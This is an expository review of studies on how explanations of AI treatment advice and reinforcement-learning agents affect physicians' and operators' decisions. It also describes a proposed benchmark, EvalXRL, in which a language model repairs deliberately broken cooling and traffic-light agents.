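Every doctor saw the explanations, so these figures can't show whether the explanations helped. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports some indirect evidence from the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking recordings were usable. Their eyes rested on the system's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nagendran and colleagues attribute this increase almost entirely to the recommendation itself, and conclude that the explanations did not appear to protect anyone from bad advice.

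The results are less certain than that. The average number of looks at an explanation rose from 75 to 94. If these are averages per explanation, as they seem to be, the four explanations account for 76 of the 258 extra looks, or about 30 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect one.

The test was also an odd one for explanations, because a doctor can reject a wildly excessive dose from the number alone. Explanations would matter more for advice that is subtly wrong. No agent had produced the advice, so an explanation could not reveal a fault in one. Doctors caught most of the dangerous doses but not all, and the results are better evidence of that than of whether explanations help.

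Here too, the doctors' ratings did not match their behaviour. They gave the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, with past cases scoring lowest at 1.4. But doctors who rated a type of explanation highly did not look at it more. Two experiments have now found that doctors' opinions of explanations are a poor predictor of how they use them, which is a good reason to distrust any study that only asks people whether an explanation was helpful.

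### Doctors who improve on the advice

The largest of these experiments, unlike the 2023 one, had a standard for judging the decisions. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked five sepsis experts to score every possible treatment for six difficult cases. They counted a doctor's choice as optimal if no other treatment scored higher.

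Their system gives the same sort of advice as the AI Clinician, but they did not train it by reinforcement learning. A neural network learned to restore patient records that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, which taught it to recognise similar patients. For a new patient, the system finds the 100 most similar cases and recommends the treatment that was followed by the fewest deaths in hospital. The experiment therefore shows how doctors use treatment advice, but it did not test how well they can understand a policy learned by reinforcement learning.

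The researchers first used weighted importance sampling to compare the system's recommendations with the original doctors' decisions for 6,928 patients. The system did better overall, but its advantage disappeared for patients with many abnormal results and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely. These are the patients for whom doctors most want help.

Then 228 American critical-care physicians treated between four and six of the difficult cases each. They had no advice for one case, chosen at random. For the others, each physician saw advice in one of three forms:

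| Advice | Optimal choices | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself and significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid. No form of advice produced a statistically significant improvement over having none. The closest result to significance was 56.3 percent with advice and 47.1 percent without, a difference that could still be due to chance.

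The single recommendation seems to have made some physicians reconsider their decisions, although Sivaraman and colleagues had expected looser advice to protect physicians' own judgement. One wrote that it "made me spend more time thinking about the patient". When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with a different use of vasopressors. These were much more often optimal than treatments further away, but with only six cases, that may partly be because the best treatments happened to be close to the recommended ones.

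The physicians followed some of the bad advice. They were more likely than unaided physicians to choose the exact treatment the system recommended, and the increase was about as large when the advice was poor as when it was good. People who saw several options relied on them more and complained that the system suggested opposite treatments with similar confidence.

The experiment varied the form of the advice and did not test whether adding an explanation helped. It is still relevant to explanations because physicians must divide their attention among everything on the screen, and the median physician spent only 106 seconds on a case. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman and colleagues had asked 25 physicians to try out eight kinds of information from the same system. They found that physicians valued information when it concerned a part of the decision that was still open and added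 to what they already knew. A list of the most important inputs often does neither, since a doctor who has just read the chart knows that the patient's blood pressure is low.

### Operators outside hospitals

None of the user studies that Rachum and colleagues review involved grid operators, building managers or traffic engineers. Their review concentrates on debugging agents and comparing methods, so it may omit some trials with these groups. Motional's test, in which the safety driver wrongly blamed a traffic cone, was informative but did not compare drivers with and without explanations.

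Most of the studies in the review used games or simulated driving, usually with people who had no experience running the system. The studies are useful mainly because several compare explanation methods on the same task. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2024) used a simulated highway to compare reward decomposition with *counterfactual outcomes*, which show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. People did better with both than with either alone.

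The heat pump example suggests that this is because an operator who wants to override an action needs to know both what will happen otherwise and how much it matters. A counterfactual outcome would show the household that leaving the pump off at 21 °C means the room cools to 19 °C and then needs an hour of heating at whatever electricity costs by then. It would not show how the agent weighs comfort against money. Reward decomposition gives those weights as numbers but leaves out the events behind them.

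Explanations can also help people notice an agent's flaws. Olson and colleagues (2021) hid the position of the player's ship from an agent that played Space Invaders. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57 to 90 percent when they saw altered game states that would have changed the agent's action. The effect is large, but the flaw was a single missing input, which is the kind of flaw that changing the inputs exposes well.

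Letting people ask their own questions has had mixed results. One system, ASQ-IT, lets users search for clips of an agent's behaviour that match a description. People who watched a fixed HIGHLIGHTS summary made more correct first guesses about the agent, and ASQ-IT's users did better only after testing and revising their ideas over several rounds. In a study of another tool, which let people edit an agent's inputs, users often didn't know which input to change first. An operator with five minutes before the next action might therefore be better off with a fixed display, while an engineer investigating a fault has time to ask questions.

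### Testing explanations on broken agents

In August 2026, Rachum and colleagues published a design for EvalXRL, a benchmark that would compare explanation methods by how much they help someone repair a faulty agent. The repairer would usually be a language model that writes code, because hiring engineers for hundreds of repairs would be slow and expensive. It would receive the agent's source code, its network and one explanation method. It could use the method as often as a budget allowed, form a theory about the fault, test it, retrain the agent and submit the result.

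Two of the three planned settings are simplified versions of systems that companies run, and the other is a small treasure hunt on a grid. The faults include:

| Agent | Fault |
|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | Trained on summer weather, then used in winter |
| Data-centre cooling | A temperature sensor that reads 5 °C too high |
| Data-centre cooling | Settings that swing back and forth, saving energy at each moment but letting equipment overheat later |
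| Traffic lights | Trained on quiet roads, then used at rush hour |
| Traffic lights | Signals that switch back and forth, which raises the number of cars passing per second while the queues grow |

The first and fourth faults involve no error in the code, so the repairer would have to work out from the agent's behaviour that conditions had changed.

The score for a repair is

(P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_healthy − P_broken),

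where each P is the agent's performance in the given condition. Results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. Suppose a healthy cooling agent scores 100, the broken one 60 and the repaired one 90. The repair then scores 30/40, or 0.75.

A capable language model might have achieved most of that without any explanation, so each method's main result is its gain over a repairer that had only the code and the agent. If that repairer reached 84, a score of 0.6, the explanation would account for the remaining 0.15. To estimate how much a perfect diagnosis would help, the researchers tell another repairer what is wrong. Rachum and colleagues expect even this repairer to score below 1 sometimes, because it can know the fault and still fail to fix it.

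They also predict that at least one method will lead to worse repairs of at least one fault than having no explanation would. This could happen when an explanation correctly reports a symptom that isn't the cause. With the faulty sensor, for example, an attribution might show that the temperature reading drives the agent's excessive cooling. A repairer could conclude that the agent is too sensitive to temperature and retrain it to respond less, without fixing the sensor. If that lowered the agent's performance from 60 to 50, the formula would give −0.25. The researchers plan to report such negative values separately, since counting them as 0 would hide the harm.

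The clinician who rejected advice because of the urea reading may have been misled in a similar way. The chart was accurate about the patient's group but was not a reason for the treatment. Nobody knows whether rejecting that advice was a mistake. The advantage of a benchmark where researchers put the faults in themselves is that they can check this.

The paper contains no results, and Rachum and colleagues leave a pilot, which they call the immediate next step, to a later paper. They caution that a language model reads tables of numbers differently from a person looking at a chart, and propose interviewing about a dozen software engineers to see whether the engineers agree with the model. They also warn that a method might score well because its instructions are clearer, not because its explanations are better. The model may also recognise standard faults from its training, and faults that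 researchers invent may differ from those that occur in real use.

Success on EvalXRL would mainly show that a method is useful to developers, because the person repairing the agent can read the source code and retrain the agent. A technician in a real data centre can usually only change the limits or switch back to the old controller. A fairer test for technicians would show them a mixture of good and bad actions, with and without an explanation, and count how many of each they stopped.
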